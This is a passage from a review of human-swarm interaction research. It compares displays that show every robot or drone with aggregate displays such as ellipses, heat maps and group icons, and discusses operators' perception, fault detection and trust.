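On average, people still answered correctly with up to 85.4% of the 2,048 robots acting at random, which left only about 300 carrying out the behaviour. Rendezvous was the easiest behaviour to recognise, as *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) also reports. Many viewers said they deliberately avoided looking at individual robots, and several said they had unfocused their eyes.

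The 85% is probably somewhat too high, because a lucky guess counted as recognition. A viewer who could recognise a behaviour only when half the robots were random, and otherwise guessed among four answers (the three behaviours and none), would still average about 64% on this measure. The real viewers did much better, so they were clearly seeing something, but an operator could not rely on being right at the 85% level.

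Participants were also worse at recognising purely random motion than at recognising any of the three behaviours. This may be partly because the random videos never got easier, while the others did after a mistake. But the result also suggests that people tend to see patterns where there are none, which could lead an operator to wait for a flock that isn't forming.

### Do people perceive swarms in a special way?

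People are unusually good at recognising a walking person from a dozen points of light on the joints. Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, tested whether people are similarly good at recognising swarms. They turned recordings of a school of 256 fish into films of white dots. Sixteen students memorised a short clip, replaying it if they liked, and then had to tell it from another clip as random dots replaced more and more of the fish. In a scrambled version, each dot kept its own path but started from a shifted position, which destroyed the pattern of the school.

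In a second experiment, four experienced observers, at least one of them an author, judged the direction of three kinds of motion: a school of fish, dots spiralling without a fixed arrangement, and dots that formed a rotating square. The table shows how much random motion people could tolerate before their accuracy fell below 75%.

| Task | Motion | Share of random dots at 75% correct |
|---|---|---|
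| Recognise a clip | School of fish | 93% |
| Recognise a clip | Scrambled school | 82% |
| Judge direction | Rotating square | 94% |
| Judge direction | School of fish | 88% |
| Judge direction | Spiral | 86% |

At 93%, only about 18 of the 256 dots still moved like fish. The gap between the real and the scrambled school shows that people use the group's arrangement, not just the separate paths. But in the second experiment the school was barely easier than the spiral and harder than the square. Seiffert and colleagues conclude that people see a swarm with the same general processes they use for any large pattern of motion, and have no special sense for how its members interact.

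Viewers would probably tolerate less noise on a real map. The random dots moved at 1.5 degrees a second and lasted a sixth of a second before jumping elsewhere, while the fish moved at about 18 degrees a second on average. A viewer could therefore ignore much of the noise just by watching the fast dots. A malfunctioning drone would look much more like its neighbours. The speed difference affects the real and scrambled clips alike, so the comparison between them still holds.

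Seiffert and colleagues infer that an abstract picture of a swarm's overall motion might serve a supervisor as well as a dot for every member, or better. Their experiments don't test this, because every display consisted of dots. The ease with which people see a pattern in dots could equally be a reason to keep the dots.

There is also some evidence that people notice more about a swarm than a simple summary would contain. *A Turing test for collective motion* (2015) used a simulated school of fish whose order and cohesion statistically matched those of real schools. Members of the public playing an online game could still tell the real fish from the simulation, though a display that reported only order and cohesion would have shown no difference. It is unclear whether the difference would matter to an operator, but it almost certainly wouldn't for choosing a site.

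For some properties, though, a computed summary should be more accurate than a person's visual estimate. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019) describes experiments in which small triangles stood for robots and people judged where the centre of the group was or would be. When the group was still, their judgements depended on where the triangles seemed to be heading. The judged centre shifted towards that point if it lay inside the group and away from it if it lay outside.

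People predicted the centre of a moving swarm more accurately when all the robots moved as one unit than when they followed a leader, and when the path was a wave instead of a single arc. This contradicts the usual view in psychology that people judge averages easily and without bias. An operator who has to place a virtual beacon in the middle of a swarm would do better with a marker at the true average position, which takes little computation and is easy to draw over the dots.

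### A readable pattern can hide failed members

In Walker's videos, viewers would still often recognise the swarm's behaviour even if about 1,750 robots did not follow it at all. This helps an operator tell what the swarm is doing, but it makes failed robots harder to notice. If an operator checks a swarm of 2,000 robots by seeing that it is still gathering, a large number of them could have failed.

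Walker did not ask viewers to estimate how many robots were out of line, but they would surely have noticed a difference between none and half. A single robot, however, is only 0.05% of the swarm, and whether anyone notices its failure depends on how it fails. A robot that drives off alone across empty ground may stand out at once, even among thousands. But if a robot's sensor dies and it keeps moving with its neighbours, it looks like the rest, and even someone who tracked its dot perfectly would not detect the fault.

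With thousands of dots, the display can be readable as a pattern but nearly useless for checking individual members. It may still help the operator notice members that stray far enough to break the pattern.

Many of the questions Roundtree and colleagues asked their operators fall between these two extremes. The question of which collectives are investigating Target 3, for example, concerns part of the swarm, perhaps a few dozen drones. Because the dots' colour showed their state, people see the drones that favour a site as a group, rather than the drones from Collective II. Giving each collective its own colour might have helped users of the individual display more than removing the dots, but the display would then have needed another way to show state.

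### What happens when the operator has other work?

One objection to these results is that the laboratory viewers had nothing else to do. Pylyshyn and Storm's students only watched ten + signs and pressed a key, while an operator also reads messages, issues commands and answers questions. Seiffert and colleagues expect supervisors of real swarms to work missions of eight hours or more and to have unrelated duties as well.

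The objection strengthens the conclusion about following individual agents. Paula Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that people noticed fewer than half of the changes to icons on a display when the changes came just as they finished another task. Following some agents also leaves less attention for the others. Alvarez and Franconeri cite earlier work showing that people who are busy tracking several targets know almost nothing about where any other particular object is. An operator watching four suspect drones would therefore be less likely to notice trouble with a fifth.

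The laboratory conditions were harder than the job in some respects. On the job, operators can move their eyes, look again, and click on a drone for details. Software can also do much of the checking. Hunt and colleagues point out that a system could often flag a vanished drone automatically, and that they used the disappearance only to measure how many drones a person can keep track of. Durlach suggests a tool that lists what changed during an interruption. Such a list would work with either kind of display, though it can include only the changes it is programmed to detect.

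The objection weakens the optimistic half of the argument more. Participants in the experiments by Walker and by Seiffert and colleagues had no other task while recognising a swarm's behaviour, so the 85% and 93% come from people giving the screen their full attention. In Walker's study, people who watched for longer before answering recognised flocking at higher levels of noise, and viewing time accounted for about 16% of the variation between them. Flocking robots need time to agree on a direction, so there may be little to see in the first few seconds. Viewing time made no difference for dispersion, and its effect for rendezvous fell just short of statistical significance.

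An operator who only glances at the map between other jobs should therefore have more trouble telling whether a swarm has begun to flock than whether it is spreading out. The viewers' strategy of unfocusing their eyes to take in the whole swarm would also conflict with a second task, because they could not read the numbers in an information window at the same time. A direct test would repeat Walker's videos with two-second glances, or with a second task, and compare the dots with a simple arrow or label that names the behaviour.

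## For which tasks does a summary match or beat a full display?

People can judge a swarm's overall behaviour from a display of every robot, but a simpler display may be enough. Walker had people predict where a swarm would end up, and later steer one, using either a display of all 256 robots or a simpler one. A cross and two ellipses worked about as well as showing every robot for both tasks. In these and other experiments, the simpler displays that did worse had usually left out information the task depended on.

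### Predicting where a swarm will end up

Twenty-six people watched simulated robots gather, flock or spread out for 30 seconds at a time. On a touch screen, they drew the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end, and they could redraw it as often as they liked while the robots moved. Each person completed 24 trials, seeing every combination of behaviour and display twice.

The individual display showed each robot's position and heading. The *ellipse display* showed only the centre cross and the two ellipses. The *edge display* showed only the robots that define the outer ellipse, and the *sample display* showed only a changing selection of robots spread through the swarm.

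Walker scored each drawing by its overlap with the swarm's final outline:

accuracy = area inside both outlines ÷ area inside at least one of them

A perfect drawing scores 100%. For a square swarm, an outline of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of the swarm's width scores 50%. An outline that is too large or too small also loses marks, so nobody could score well by circling half the map.

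People averaged 51.2% with the ellipse display and 50.5% with the individual display, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both were significantly better than the sample display (46.9%) and the edge display (45.5%). Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016) reported the same pattern in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*.

The two displays may still differ, even though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The published p-values imply a standard error of about 1.4 points for a difference between displays, so the ellipse display could plausibly be from 2 points worse to 3.4 points better. The real range is wider, because the analysis treats about 1,650 predictions as independent although they came from only 26 people. Still, hiding the robots seems unlikely to make predictions much worse.

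The scoring method may have helped the ellipse display. The software compared the *convex hull* of the viewer's drawing with that of the final swarm. A convex hull is the shape a rubber band takes when it snaps tight around a set of points, so it has no holes or inward curves, which are the features an ellipse hides. If a swarm ended up in two clumps, a viewer who drew one outline around both could get full marks. But all three practice trials used the individual display, which may have given that display a small advantage.

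Accuracy depended more on what the swarm was doing than on the display. It averaged 65.8% when the robots spread out, 43.1% when they gathered and 40.0% when they flocked. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring method, as Walker points out, because a small slip of the finger lowers the score more when the swarm is small. A drawing that is 2 metres off scores 67% for a square swarm 10 metres across, but 90% for one 40 metres across.

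An early prediction gives an operator more time to act. For predictions made in the first 15 seconds, performance did not differ between displays overall, but it did for two behaviours. When the robots were gathering, people did better with the ellipse display (37.5%) than with the sample display (31.7%). When the robots were spreading out, people did better with the individual display (66.3%) than with the edge (61.6%) or sample (61.2%) displays.

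The ellipse display's advantage for gathering robots may come from its cross, which showed roughly where the robots would meet. Each robot heads for the midpoint between the extreme coordinates of its neighbours, and the cross marks the midpoint between the extreme coordinates of the whole swarm.

Walker expected the ellipse display to struggle with flocking because it shows no headings, and predicted that at least one of the displays showing only some of the robots would beat it. The results showed no such advantage. The cross in the ellipse display moves with the swarm, so someone who watches it for a few seconds can see which way the swarm is going.

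### Steering a swarm to a goal

In the next experiment, 21 people guided a swarm of 256 robots to a goal 80 metres away, past 20 randomly placed obstacles. Participants set the swarm's direction by dragging a line on the screen. They could also switch the swarm to a compact mode, which slowed it from 2 to 1.5 metres a second but made it less likely to break apart. Each person completed three trials with each display. The simulation paused at three random moments in each trial, and the person drew the swarm's outline and its average heading.

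| Display | Time to goal | Estimate of outline | Estimate of heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | as fast as ellipse and sample | joint best | best |
| Ellipse | as fast as individual and sample | joint best | between best and worst |
| Sample | as fast as individual and ellipse | worse | between best and worst |
| Edge | slowest | worse | worst |

The swarm also took the longest path with the edge display, but the overall test for path length fell just short of significance (p = 0.063). In the discussion, Walker counts the sample display as equal to the individual display for heading estimates, but in the reported test the individual display beat all three others.

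Estimating the swarm's heading less accurately did little harm to steering. The accuracy of operators' estimates accounted for only about 5% of the variation in time to goal. The operators had chosen the heading themselves, so they knew roughly where the swarm should go and could correct it when the cross drifted off course.

The sample display did much better here than in the prediction experiment. Walker suggests this was because it preserved the swarm's location and rough shape, which matter more for steering than its exact boundary. Showing the robots that responded first probably also helped. With every display, the operator's command went to leaders spread through the swarm, and the other robots copied them. The sample display chose its robots by the same method, so the operator could watch the leaders turn.

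The evidence that three of the displays are equally good for steering isn't very strong. The random obstacles made some trials harder than others, and this variation could hide a difference of a few seconds between displays. The test statistics also correspond to 237 trials, but 21 people doing 12 trials each should have produced 252. If the missing trials were ones in which the swarm never reached the goal, it would matter whether one display had more of them.

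An obstacle can also split a swarm, and a single ellipse would hide the split. This does not seem to have slowed operators down much, perhaps because splits were rare or because operators learned to treat a sudden widening of the ellipse as a warning.

### When the radio link is slow

The earlier bandwidth experiment, mentioned in the first section, had a similar result with a smaller swarm. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues asked 25 people to steer 30 simulated robots around an open area. One coloured target was hidden in each of six regions. The regions' boundaries appeared on a paper map but not on the screen, and after ten minutes the participants had to match each colour to its region.

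When the operator clicked on a point, each robot turned towards it with a random error whose standard deviation was 60 degrees. Neighbouring robots then averaged their headings until they agreed. If all 30 stayed in contact, their agreed heading would typically be off by about 11 degrees (60 ÷ √30), but a group of five that broke away would be off by about 27 degrees. The operator therefore had to keep the swarm together and judge whether the robots had agreed on a direction yet.

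Each person worked under three conditions. With high bandwidth, the screen showed every robot and updated twice a second. With medium bandwidth, it showed an ellipse based on the spread of the robots' positions and a measure of the spread of their headings. Groups that broke away could report separately, so one ellipse did not have to represent the whole swarm. With low bandwidth, one robot reported at a time and the screen kept the last 21 reports, which could include more than one from the same robot.

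Nunnally and colleagues found that the swarm held together about equally well with medium and high bandwidth, and less well with low bandwidth. They measured this with a number calculated from the network of robots in radio contact, which is zero if the network has split and rises as the links become denser. They calculated it for the largest connected group, as long as that group contained more than half of the robots. People also gave fewer commands with low bandwidth, probably because they had to wait to see what the robots were doing.

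These figures measure the swarm's connections and the pace of commands, not how many targets people matched correctly. In *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues (2012) do report that people performed the search task well with medium and high bandwidth and poorly with low bandwidth.

The summary probably worked so well because it gave a figure for the spread of headings, which told the operator directly whether the robots were moving the same way. With every robot on the screen, the operator had to watch all 30 and judge this by eye. The low-bandwidth screen also showed individual robots, but its information was old and patchy, so the current summary was more useful.

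### Going to a place or avoiding it

In a 2018 experiment by Roundtree, Manning and Adams, people identified a swarm's task more accurately with displays that included the individual robots. The experiment compared five displays of a swarm that was either going to a place or avoiding one, sometimes with obstacles in the way. In their summary of earlier work, Roundtree and colleagues say the experiment's abstract displays, which included convex hulls and directed arrows, performed worse than the traditional ones.

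The geometry of those displays is a possible explanation. If a swarm passes a building on both sides, a convex hull around the robots would cover the building, although no robot is there. An arrow for the average heading could mislead the viewer even more. If half the robots turn 30 degrees left and the other half 30 degrees right, the average still points straight at the building. The dots would show two streams with a gap between them, and a heat map probably would too.

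An operator also needs to see individual robots when a command acts on particular ones. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), 31 people used a tablet to guide robots through hazards to a hidden target. Each robot's color showed whether it was active, dead or trapped. To free a trapped robot, the user swiped near it, which also pushed any other robots within a set distance. Neither an ellipse around the swarm nor a count of trapped robots would show the user where to swipe.

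### Adding information to the dots

A designer can also keep the dots and add information to them. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had 21 people search for targets with 40 robots, all shown on the screen. In two conditions, messages took 10 seconds to travel each way, so people waited 20 seconds to see the effect of a command. In one of these, the screen also showed a pale shadow where each robot would be in 20 seconds if it kept its current speed and heading.

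| Condition | Targets found | High-density area covered per second |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 1.47 square metres |
| Delay | 16.71 | 0.98 square metres |
| Delay with predicted positions | 18.86 | 1.24 square metres |

The shadows doubled the number of robot symbols, yet people recovered about two-thirds of the targets and about half of the coverage they had lost to the delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the predictions removed the delay's harm, because the results did not differ significantly from those without a delay. They do not report whether the improvement over the delayed display without shadows was significant. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an operator's performance depends mainly on the number of symbols on the screen.

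Extra information doesn't always help this much. In another experiment in Walker's dissertation, 22 people searched for targets with 32 robots. Everyone saw the robots, but one group also saw lines between robots in radio contact and a graph of the swarm's area and recent finds. That group did not verify significantly more targets (p = 0.104). It saw more targets and explored more area, but those differences weren't significant either. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

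### What people prefer

People's preferences are a poor guide to which display works best. In the prediction experiment, most participants ranked the individual display first and the ellipse display a distant second, although they predicted equally well with both. In the steering experiment, the individual display was only slightly more popular than the ellipse display. People liked the sample display least, but they were slower with the edge display than with it, and their rankings did not correlate with their performance.

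Soorati and colleagues asked about preferences in more detail when they compared dots and heat maps. Each of the 100 participants watched a 35-second video of each display, dots first, and chose the one they would prefer in each of seven situations.

| Situation | Prefer heat map | Prefer individual drones |
|---|---|---|
| A larger swarm | 79 | 21 |
| Time is critical | 72 | 28 |
| Showing motion and coverage | 69 | 31 |
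| Communication is limited | 57 | 43 |
| Time is not critical | 57 | 43 |
| Being transparent with the operator | 56 | 44 |
| Detecting errors | 26 | 74 |

Participants' display preferences were statistically significant for a larger swarm, urgent work, motion and coverage, and detecting errors. They also rated the heat map higher for usability and acceptance. Soorati and colleagues take this as evidence that heat maps are more effective, but participants had no task to perform, so the study can only show which display they liked.

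The participants' answers about larger swarms are also partly guesswork, because none of them saw more than 50 drones. They all saw the dots before the heat map, so the heat map may have benefited from their already understanding the scene. Their preference for dots when looking for errors fits the finding on going to or avoiding a place, but they did not have to find any.

A display can also change operators' trust and workload without changing their results. In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) had 120 people use a simulated swarm to look for casualties in a park. Half could request a sharper picture of a possible casualty, and the rest had to decide from a blurry one. Those who could request sharper pictures trusted the swarm more and reported a higher workload, but they did not correctly identify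 significantly more casualties. For each sharper picture, a drone had to fly out from its base and back, so the delay may have cancelled some of the benefit.

This makes results such as Ahlskog's (2024) hard to interpret. Ahlskog reports that a heat-map-guided interface for search-and-rescue drones reduced cognitive load and increased trust. Both effects are useful, but they don't show that operators would find people sooner.

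### What the summary has to keep

An aggregate display shows enough for a task if any two situations that look the same on it call for the same action. An ellipse is enough when the operator only has to move a compact swarm towards a goal, since the best command is probably the same however the robots are arranged inside it, but not when the operator has to know whether the swarm has split.

This explains when an aggregate display can match an individual one, but not when it will do better. The dots usually contain the same information, so a summary can only do better if people find that information hard to extract. People are good at judging the centre and extent of a group by eye, which is probably why the ellipse display performed about as well as the individual display. In the experiment with four collectives, operators needed to know the share of drones that supported each site, which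 is hard to judge from dots, so icons that showed this support could help more.

The choice of summary may also matter. Bhagat Smith and colleagues designed *Informed* icons, which include the likelihood that a collective will choose the best site. On hard problems, users of these icons chose the best site 87.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for users of the *Simple* icons. On easy problems, *Informed* users did worse, at 91.8% compared with 96.9%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they are consistent with a forecast being most useful when the right choice is not obvious.

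This explanation could be made to fit any result, since a missing variable is easy to find after a display has failed. Walker used similar reasoning in advance, with mixed success. The individual display was best for judging heading, as expected, but the ellipse display was not the worst, because people could infer direction from its movement. A stronger test would have operators do two tasks with the same swarm and displays, one that needs only the swarm's position and one that depends on a gap in the middle. The ellipse should match the dots on the first task and do worse on the second.

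The table compares performance with each simpler display to performance with the individual display, and leaves out preferences.

| Task | Simpler display | Agents | Outcome | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the final outline (Walker) | Centre and two ellipses | 256 | About equal | Centre and extent remain visible |
| Predict the final outline (Walker) | Edge or sample of robots | 256 | Worse | Viewer has to fill in the rest of the swarm |
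| Steer to a goal (Walker) | Centre and two ellipses | 256 | About equal in time | Position and drift are enough to correct the course |
| Steer to a goal (Walker) | Sample of robots | 256 | About equal in time | Shows rough shape and the robots that respond first |
| Steer to a goal (Walker) | Edge robots only | 256 | Slower | Inside of the swarm is hidden |
| Judge average heading (Walker) | Centre and two ellipses | 256 | Worse | Viewer has to infer heading from movement |
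| Keep a searching swarm together (Nunnally and colleagues) | Ellipses and spread of headings | 30 | About equal | Agreement on direction appears as a figure |
| Tell going to a place from avoiding it (Roundtree, Manning and Adams) | Abstract displays, including hulls and arrows | – | Worse | Gaps and separate streams disappear |
| Choose the best site (Roundtree and colleagues) | One icon per collective | 800 | Better | Support is hard to count from dots |

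## What is missed when individual agents are hidden?

A cross and two ellipses were enough to steer a compact swarm whose members all behaved alike. The more the members differ in location, equipment or condition, the more an operator can miss when individual members are hidden. The simplest case is a swarm that splits around an obstacle, where the loss of information is easy to calculate.

### A swarm split by a building

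Suppose 200 drones pass a building 100 metres wide in two groups of 100. Each group fills a circle with a radius of 20 metres. One circle is centred 80 metres west of the middle of the building and the other 80 metres east.

The swarm's average position is then the middle of the building, where there are no drones. The smallest ellipse around both groups is about 239 metres long and 55 metres wide. It covers roughly 10,300 square metres, but the groups occupy only 2,500 of them, so about three-quarters of the ellipse contains no drones.

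Two ellipses, one for each group, would show the gap, and so would a heat map with cells 20 metres square. If grid lines cross at the centre of each group, each group occupies four cells, with 25 drones in each, and the cells over the building stay blank.

Now suppose one drone leaves the eastern group and stops 200 metres north of that group's centre.

| Display | The split | The stray drone |
|---|---|---|
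| Average position | Hidden; the marker sits on the building | Marker moves 1 metre |
| Midpoint of the extreme coordinates | Hidden; the marker sits on the building | Marker moves 90 metres |
| One ellipse | Hidden | Ellipse stretches north |
| Two ellipses | Visible | Eastern ellipse becomes nearly eight times as large |
| Heat map | Visible | One cell at 4% of the strongest colour |
| Individual drones | Visible | A lone dot on open ground |

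The stretched eastern ellipse would show the operator that something had changed, but it would look like a column of drones heading north. If the software ignored outliers when drawing the ellipse, the stray drone would disappear from the display. The software also first has to work out that there are two groups.

The stray drone's cell is pale on the heat map and easy to overlook. Colouring each cell by log₂(1 + n), where n is its number of drones, would raise the stray's cell from 4% to 21% of the strongest colour. But dense cells would become harder to tell apart, since a cell with 20 drones would get 93% of the colour of one with 25.

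### Faults, roles and old positions

Totals can hide differences between agents. In the site-selection task, the software accepts a *decide* command once 60 of a collective's 200 drones favour a site. If 55 drones favour a site after visiting it and an attacker controls five more, the icon looks the same as it would with 60 honest supporters. Showing each drone as a dot would not help much, because the compromised drones would be green too. The operator could notice them only by their movement, for instance if they never flew to the site.

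A faulty robot can also mislead its neighbours. *Trust-Aware Behavior Reflection for Robot Swarm Self-Healing* describes how wrong information from faulty robots can break up a swarm or send it in the wrong direction. Cui (2026) explains in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection* that the neighbours may then impair others, so a larger swarm can be less reliable than a small one. An ellipse might show the swarm drifting, but not which robot started the drift. With dots, an operator who happened to be watching might see the first robot go wrong.

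Differences in equipment matter when a few agents do a job that the others can't. Suppose 20 of the 200 drones carry the radio relays that link the rest to the hub. If all 20 fail, the display would correctly show 90% of the drones as working, even though those drones had lost their link to the hub. Separate counts for each type of drone would reveal the failure, but with three types, a hub icon that shows four states would need twelve numbers instead of four.

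Old position reports can make one group look like two. If a compact group of 200 drones flies east at 60 kilometres an hour and half of its reports are 12 seconds old, 100 drones appear 200 metres behind the others. A heat map would show two groups. Individual dots would show the same error, but a designer could fade each dot as its report ages. A summary combines old and new reports, so it would need a separate warning that some are old.

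Operators do much worse without any overview of positions. In *Human-Robot Swarm Interaction with Limited Situational Awareness* (Kapellmann-Zafra, Salomons and colleagues, 2016), people helped 25 simulated robots gather in one cluster, in an arena that two walls divided into three areas. The operator could connect to one randomly chosen robot at a time, see through its camera or read its other sensors, and give orders that spread to the robots around it.

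Sixteen untrained people saw the whole arena from above during the first of three ten-minute trials, and 90% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster. In the next two trials, the same people worked without that view, and the share was 49% and then 59%. They did not do significantly better in those trials than a program that issued random commands. With no operator, 42% of the robots ended up in the largest cluster.

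The experiment had no aggregate display, so it doesn't show that an operator needs to see each robot. One number for each of the three areas might have helped almost as much as the full view. Practice also made up for much of the loss. Three members of the development team, who had trained for several hours, averaged 85% without the overview. They requested more sensor readings than untrained people and waited 43 seconds on average before their first command, which gave the robots time to gather by themselves.

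### Do people notice failing members when they can see them?

People prefer dots when looking for errors, but experiments on whether they can use dots to find failing robots are discouraging, which weakens the case for keeping the dots.

In *Detecting Swarm Degradation* (Capiola, Johnson and colleagues, 2023), people watched simulated flocks and tried to identify when some robots stopped following the swarm's consensus and how much of the swarm was affected. They did poorly at both tasks, as in the earlier experiment that this study repeated. The researchers also ran a clustering algorithm on the same simulations and found clusters that correlated with the swarm's reliability. A display of those clusters might therefore show an operator more about failures than a display of individual robots, although the method still needs work before it can run in real time.

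Identifying the cause is difficult too. In *Detecting and classifying degradation in robotic swarms*, Bullock, Noyes and colleagues (2023) asked people to detect degraded behaviour in a simulated search-and-rescue swarm and say whether the robots responsible were faulty or malicious. Accuracy depended on the kind of degradation, and people who interacted more with the swarm were not significantly more accurate. Bullock and colleagues conclude that operators will tend to need specific training for this task.

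Hiding the dots may therefore make the operator much less likely to notice a robot that strays onto open ground, but only slightly less likely to notice one that fails within the flock.

### Visible failures and trust in the whole swarm

Failures affect how people judge a swarm, even though people may not count them well. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) found in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* that people tend to base their decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because they can't clearly perceive how well it is performing.

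Seeing degraded robots can make people trust a swarm less than its results deserve. In an online experiment, Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms*, varied the share of degraded robots in a swarm searching for targets. The more robots had degraded, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for the number of targets it found. People also judged it to be less cohesive and worse at avoiding obstacles, finding targets and exploring.

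An earlier laboratory experiment with real money at stake gave less clear results. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues (2021) paid 23 people ten cents for each target that a swarm of 256 simulated robots found. One minute into each three-minute search, some robots degraded, and the participant could then change the swarm's heading once. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

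| Robots degraded | Trustworthiness | Intention to rely on the swarm | Average delay before stepping in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33 seconds |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19 seconds |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25 seconds |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26 seconds |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 29 seconds |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14 seconds |

The share of degraded robots had no statistically significant effect on any of the three measures. But both ratings were highest with the fewest failures, and the pandemic had cut the experiment short, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The screen also announced each degradation, so the results show how people react to known failures, not whether they would spot them.

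The trust ratings did not correlate with how soon people stepped in, so lower trust on a questionnaire may not change what an operator does. If it does, showing the dots could lead an operator to give up on a swarm that has lost some members but is still working well, as swarms are supposed to. An operator who can't see the losses may keep relying on a swarm that is no longer working well. Capiola and colleagues recommend that designers show both the swarm's performance and its health. Counts of targets found and working robots could do this without any dots.

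Distrust of one machine doesn't always spread to the others. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports an experiment by US Air Force researcher Joseph Lyons and colleagues in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated drones at a time. One unreliable drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other three. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The pilots could also judge four drones one by one, whereas someone watching 256 identical dots may have to judge the swarm as a whole.

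### Showing individuals only when the operator needs them

A designer can show individual agents only some of the time. With *zoom levels*, each group appears as one icon on the full map and turns into dots for individual agents as the operator zooms in. Zooming in separates crowded dots, but magnifying the map by a factor of four leaves only a sixteenth of it in view.

*Grouped icons* open when the operator clicks on them. In the example with the building, the map would show icons labelled 100, 99 and 1. The stray would be much easier to see than on the heat map because it would have its own icon, unless the software merged it with the nearest group.

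A *filter* removes a whole class of objects, such as all drones that are working normally. *Dimming* leaves them in place but makes them fainter. *Highlighting* makes the exceptions stand out.

The best evidence for dimming comes from naval air defence. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and respond to threats. An algorithm continually rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

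Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25% compared with a display without dimming. It helped most with more peripheral threats, perhaps because faint neighbours interfere less with objects the user isn't looking at. It had very little effect on which aircraft people judged to be threats, and 25 of the 27 participants preferred it.

The users distrusted the algorithm's ratings to an appropriate degree and spot-checked them, which they could do because the dimmed aircraft were still on the screen. A filter or a closed group icon would have made that harder. The result may not carry over fully to a collective, though. Its drones probably differ less from one another than hostile aircraft differ from harmless ones, so the software would have less information on which to base its ratings.

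In *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps*, Martens, Wickens and colleagues (2004) tested brightness in a task that involved sending vehicles to destinations on a cluttered map. They varied the intensity of the vehicles in one experiment and of the destinations in the other. Some questions concerned only vehicles or only destinations, while others required people to combine the two. Questions that combine them matter for supervision because an operator who dims the drones to read the sites may next have to work out which drones are near which site.

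Removing objects altogether has a clearer drawback, because people need time to bring them back. In 2001, Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens compared removing symbols from electronic battlefield maps with coding them by colour and brightness. When people could remove whole classes of symbols, the time they needed to retrieve information outweighed the benefit of a sparser map.

### A display of coordination failures

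Dimming depends on a score for each object, but some failures exist only in the relation between robots. When two robots push a bar together, both may be working perfectly, yet the bar turns sideways because one pushes faster. *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, by Kaminka and Elmaliach, describes a display built for this kind of problem and tested with real Sony AIBO robot dogs.

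In the pushing task, the operator drove one robot while the other tried to keep level with it. The display showed each robot as a dot, with a line between them that tilted when one fell behind. Nineteen operators kept the robots closer to level with this display than with the robots' camera images. Adding the camera images to the display did not help further.

The second task used three robots in a triangle. The operator drove the leader and the other two followed. A follower's dot grew to medium size when it began to report intermittent trouble tracking the leader, and to large when the formation had essentially broken. A dashed line marked the distance at which the followers were likely to lose sight of the leader, so the operator could slow down before that happened.

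Twenty-five operators each tried three interfaces on three courses. With the new display, they generally finished sooner and the followers lost the leader less often. On the two easier courses, operators did best with the new display and only the leader's camera. They did significantly better this way than with cameras from the leader and both followers but without the display.

The display demonstrates that the position of a dot can represent something more useful than a place on the map. It still gave every robot a dot, though, so it isn't evidence that operators can do without individuals. Extending the idea to 200 drones would require a definition of correct coordination. That definition is obvious for a triangle, but an exploring collective has no correct shape, and a drone far from all the others may be doing exactly what it should.

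Kaminka and Elmaliach's position data were also uncertain, because the robots estimated their positions from their own cameras and distance sensors. The software averaged recent readings to keep the dots from jumping about, but such averaging causes a delay. If a robot drifts steadily, an average over the last four seconds shows where it was about two seconds ago.

### Moving between the group and one robot

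An operator who sees a failing robot on the display may want to intervene. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) describes a tablet app that lets people give orders at several levels. The operator can drag a virtual copy of an object to a new place and have the robots move the real one, circle a group of robots and move it as a unit, or move a single robot. Dragging one robot onto an object assigns it to the team carrying that object, which is useful for replacing a damaged member.

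Twenty-eight students worked in pairs with eight real robots to move two objects into position. In one condition, both partners could use every level of control. In the other condition, one partner could move only objects and the other could move only single robots.

When every level was available, partners shared the work more evenly. Those who would otherwise have moved only objects were more engaged but also reported more work. The published rankings imply that about 13 of these 14 people found this version more mentally demanding. Partners who would otherwise have moved only single robots had about the same overall workload.

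The experiment tested control rather than visibility, since the robots were visible in both conditions. The restricted condition also gave each partner a fixed role and a fixed part of the floor, so the level of control was not the only difference. The experiment still suggests that access to individual robots keeps operators involved but takes some effort. An operator with 800 drones could hardly make that effort for all of them.

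### What it costs to reveal agents on demand

An operator who checks four collectives once a minute, and needs three seconds to open, inspect and close each one, spends a fifth of their time on these checks. The opened details also cover part of the map, as the information windows did in the experiment by Roundtree and colleagues. Operators under pressure will probably check less often, and a missed failure could matter most at those times.

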